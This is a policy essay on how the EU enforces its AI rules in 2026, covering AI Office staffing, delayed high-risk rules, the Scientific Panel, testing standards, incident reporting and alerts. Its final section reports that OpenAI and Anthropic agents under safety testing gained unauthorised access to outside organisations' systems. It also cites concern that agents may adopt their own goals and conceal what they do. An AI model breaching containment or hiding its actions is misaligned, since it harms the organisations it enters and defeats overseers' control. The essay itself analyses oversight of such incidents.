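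Dialogue is a sensible way to start, since regulators need to learn how companies test their models. It also suits a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July 2026. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More money would only partly solve the staff shortage, because few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

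The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The 36-person unit will also have to check the answers.

Reports differ on the date. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September. The earlier date is more likely. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he is closer to the recipients, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler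 leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The confusion may come from a statement by Virkkunen that Boursorama reported on 1 September (*IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported. These early steps test whether companies will answer questions, not whether the Commission would order a model off the market.

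### From Paris to Évian

Von der Leyen's emphasis changed after Bletchley Park. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she said that earlier meetings had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was about action, by which she mostly meant investment and adoption. She announced an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €50 billion she added that day, and promised very large computing centres modelled on the CERN physics laboratory.

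Von der Leyen still defended the AI Act, but now mainly because it made things easier for businesses by giving them one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. She also promised to "cut red tape". She did not mention the AI Office, model testing or incident reports.

Nine months later the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Germany's Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed looser rules for industrial AI because other laws already covered many products. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, warned that moving every sector out would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The final law moved only machinery to its own sector's rules, but it lets the Commission limit overlapping duties for other products.

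The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, set new dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and access to education, 16 months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Both problems were real, but the delay affects the rules for the decisions about people's lives that Holweg had considered most urgent. The EU now enforces rules on the models themselves before most of its rules on high-risk applications, the reverse of the order that France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023.

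The amendments weakened parts of the Act but kept the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models. They gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise, including those built into very large online platforms, and required the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, without setting a number. From 2 December 2026, they also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

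At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, von der Leyen again addressed the safety of new models. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone because it could not readily check each user's nationality. Von der Leyen argued that Europe and the United States shared an interest in letting their citizens and companies use the best models safely, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. She called on G7 countries to share information and cooperate through independent bodies that would evaluate models before release.

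This was closer to her Bletchley Park speech than to her Paris speech, but she still made the economic argument for faster adoption. The Anthropic episode had also shown that Europe could lose access to American models overnight. Her proposal goes further than the AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models and lets the Commission examine them, but does not require an independent body to approve each one before release.

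## The four pillars in practice

By December 2026 the EU had built some version of all four pillars, but each depended heavily on the AI Office. Outside the EU, cooperation was mostly voluntary and had gone furthest on testing. The AI Office's questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents, the first case to involve all four pillars, was still open.

### Independent scientists

For this pillar to be complete, scientists independent of AI companies would need public money, enough computing power and access to the most capable models. The EU has made the most progress in appointing the scientists. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

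*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which von der Leyen signed, sets the panel's membership rules. Experts serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. The European Commission's list has 11 members from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese national. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is among the 11 and now sits on both the UN and EU panels.

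These rules protect the panel from company influence better than the UN's arrangements, which do not exclude people who work for technology companies. But the ban on contracts covers experts but not their employers, and organisations that specialise in testing models often work under agreements with developers.

The rules do less to separate the panel from the regulator it advises. The Commission chooses the members, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. One member, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post the Commission announced in August 2026. Members are paid only for work the AI Office has requested, so a member who pursues a concern independently is apparently not paid for it.

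Access to models has formally improved. Until the summer of 2026, it depended on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for example, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Agence Europe reported. Since 10 August, an EU regulation has set out the technical means by which providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts to examine it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Panel members can carry out these evaluations.

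However, the scientists still depend on the Commission for access. Panel members can request a company's documents for their work only if at least a third of the panel supports the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Scientists outside the panel gain no right to examine a model. On 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

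The supercomputers that von der Leyen offered to testers in 2023 are useful for studying models with public weights, but less so for closed models, which run on their developers' machines.

The UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report assess evidence that others have produced. Most public bodies that run their own tests on AI models are national institutes.

### Testing standards

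The countries and companies at Bletchley Park agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, according to the UK Government. Besides an agreement to run tests, an accepted standard requires a written procedure that gives comparable results in different laboratories, and governments willing to rely on one another's findings.

The institutes that Sunak and Harris announced in 2023 became the core of a wider network. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and the AI Office represents the EU. In July 2025 the network held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises help testers discover why their results differ, which they need to know before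 they can write a standard.

The network's politics have changed since then. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It renamed the center again in October 2026. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

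The new name suits the technical work well, since standards need comparable measurements. But an American agency with orders to resist foreign rules is unlikely to accept a test that the EU could use to restrict American models. Agreement on how to measure a risk therefore seems much more likely than agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

The EU's nearest equivalent to a standard is the code of practice that companies can sign to show that their general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the companies named earlier have signed the code, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

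Part of the code turns von der Leyen's "culture of responsibility" into specific commitments. Signatories must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work of managing it, and who provides assurance that this work is adequate. They must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. These commitments come close to the traceable responsibility she asked for, at least inside companies that sign. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret them and offers a checklist.

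A company can fulfil all of this and still use a poor test. The EU has also had to work out who is competent to test a model. The AI Office held a workshop on the skills and independence that outside evaluators need, summarised in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has sought experts' advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. Neither the EU's voluntary code, which is backed by binding duties, nor the joint exercises in the wider world yet amount to the internationally accepted procedure that von der Leyen described.

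### Incident reporting

The AI Act now requires some of the incident reports that von der Leyen wanted. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which covers an event or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
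- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to know what to report. The definition also depends on harm, so an error that someone catches in time generally falls outside it, whereas aviation collects reports of such errors too.

The duties differ for two kinds of AI:

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
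|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | The provider | The provider |
| To whom? | The national authority where the incident happened | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast? | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most severe cases | "Without undue delay" |
| From when? | Planned for August 2026, before the EU postponed its high-risk rules | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

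Because of the postponement, the first duty will probably have little practical effect until December 2027. Besides recording accidents, the duty is meant to let authorities spot harmful patterns through what the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls an "early warning system".

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office also gathers the evidence for fines, so companies still have reason to be guarded.

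Providers must inform the authorities but need not inform the public. Other developers may therefore never learn what went wrong, which removes much of the benefit von der Leyen saw in aviation.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor and has a common reporting framework. The European Commission wants its own rules to align with that framework. A shared format would make reports from different countries easier to compare, but the OECD cannot compel a company to file one. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents but does not oblige them to.

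### Alerts

The EU Scientific Panel is the closest thing to the "trusted flaggers" of von der Leyen's fourth pillar. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter tier of rules (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the text). The procedure has four steps:

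1. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. The alert must give reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.
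4. Before it acts, it informs the AI Board, where member states sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The AI Office must therefore make a decision, but it need not act on the warning. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. That is reasonable for a complicated accusation against a company, but slow for a fast-moving problem. The panel can adopt a "silence procedure" for its votes, which might save some time. Under such a procedure, a proposal typically passes unless members object by a deadline.

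The system also started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the Commission's plan in July 2025 to rely on alerts starting that August, a year before it gained full investigative powers. But applications for the panel stayed open until September 2025, and its members were not appointed until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of the twelve months before the Commission gained those powers.

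No qualified alert was publicly known by early December 2026, and the Commission's account of the November meeting mentions none. One could still exist, because the regulation does not expressly require the secretariat to publish alerts.

Other people can raise concerns through channels that the AI Office opened for the start of enforcement. Anyone can complain about the providers of AI systems that the office supervises. People who work with providers can report possible violations securely through a separate whistleblower tool, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer through their own channel. The office promises to keep complaints and reports confidential.

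Reports through all these channels go to Brussels. The rules on qualified alerts do not require the AI Office to warn governments outside Europe, other developers or the organisations at risk, although von der Leyen wanted an international system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* identifies another gap, the response after a warning. It argues that the risk of humans losing control of an AI system is becoming more plausible but "remain[s] unaddressed", and that emergency response protocols could help.

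### The 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The public knows about these incidents largely because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and that by 1 October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems. Members of the EU Scientific Panel worried that many other incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions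 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The EU said little in public at first. Soares quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, as calling Europe's response "silence" in late July. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the investigation public on 14 October.

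The EU Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already published a brief on the OpenAI incident, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The UN panel concluded that the companies' basic cybersecurity had fallen short, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Only regulators, however, can demand answers. The US Federal Trade Commission also sent demands to both companies on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited Axios.

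The incidents also complicate the second pillar. The agents were undergoing safety tests when they reached other organisations, so the testing itself created a risk. A good international standard would have to cover how to contain a model during a test as well as what to measure.

The AI Office already knew about the incidents, so it did not need a qualified alert to begin, but about three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the formal requests. The delay had partly legal causes, but this does not look like the swift response that von der Leyen placed "above all else".

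On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Whether the Commission can go further depends on an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes from a test has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The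 Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc reported another possible argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

Scannell's reading seems stronger for a model that nobody outside the company can use, because the exemption was written for that stage. The Commission has a better case when the model was already on sale, because the provider then has a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks. Faisal reported that Anthropic's incidents involved two named Claude models and an unreleased one, so the answer may differ between incidents.

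The dispute also affects whether future incidents must be reported. Herbosch, a member of the EU Scientific Panel, argues that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that later ones may not be. Even the Commission's broader interpretation would not cover an escape that the developer stopped in time, or one that harmed only organisations outside the EU.
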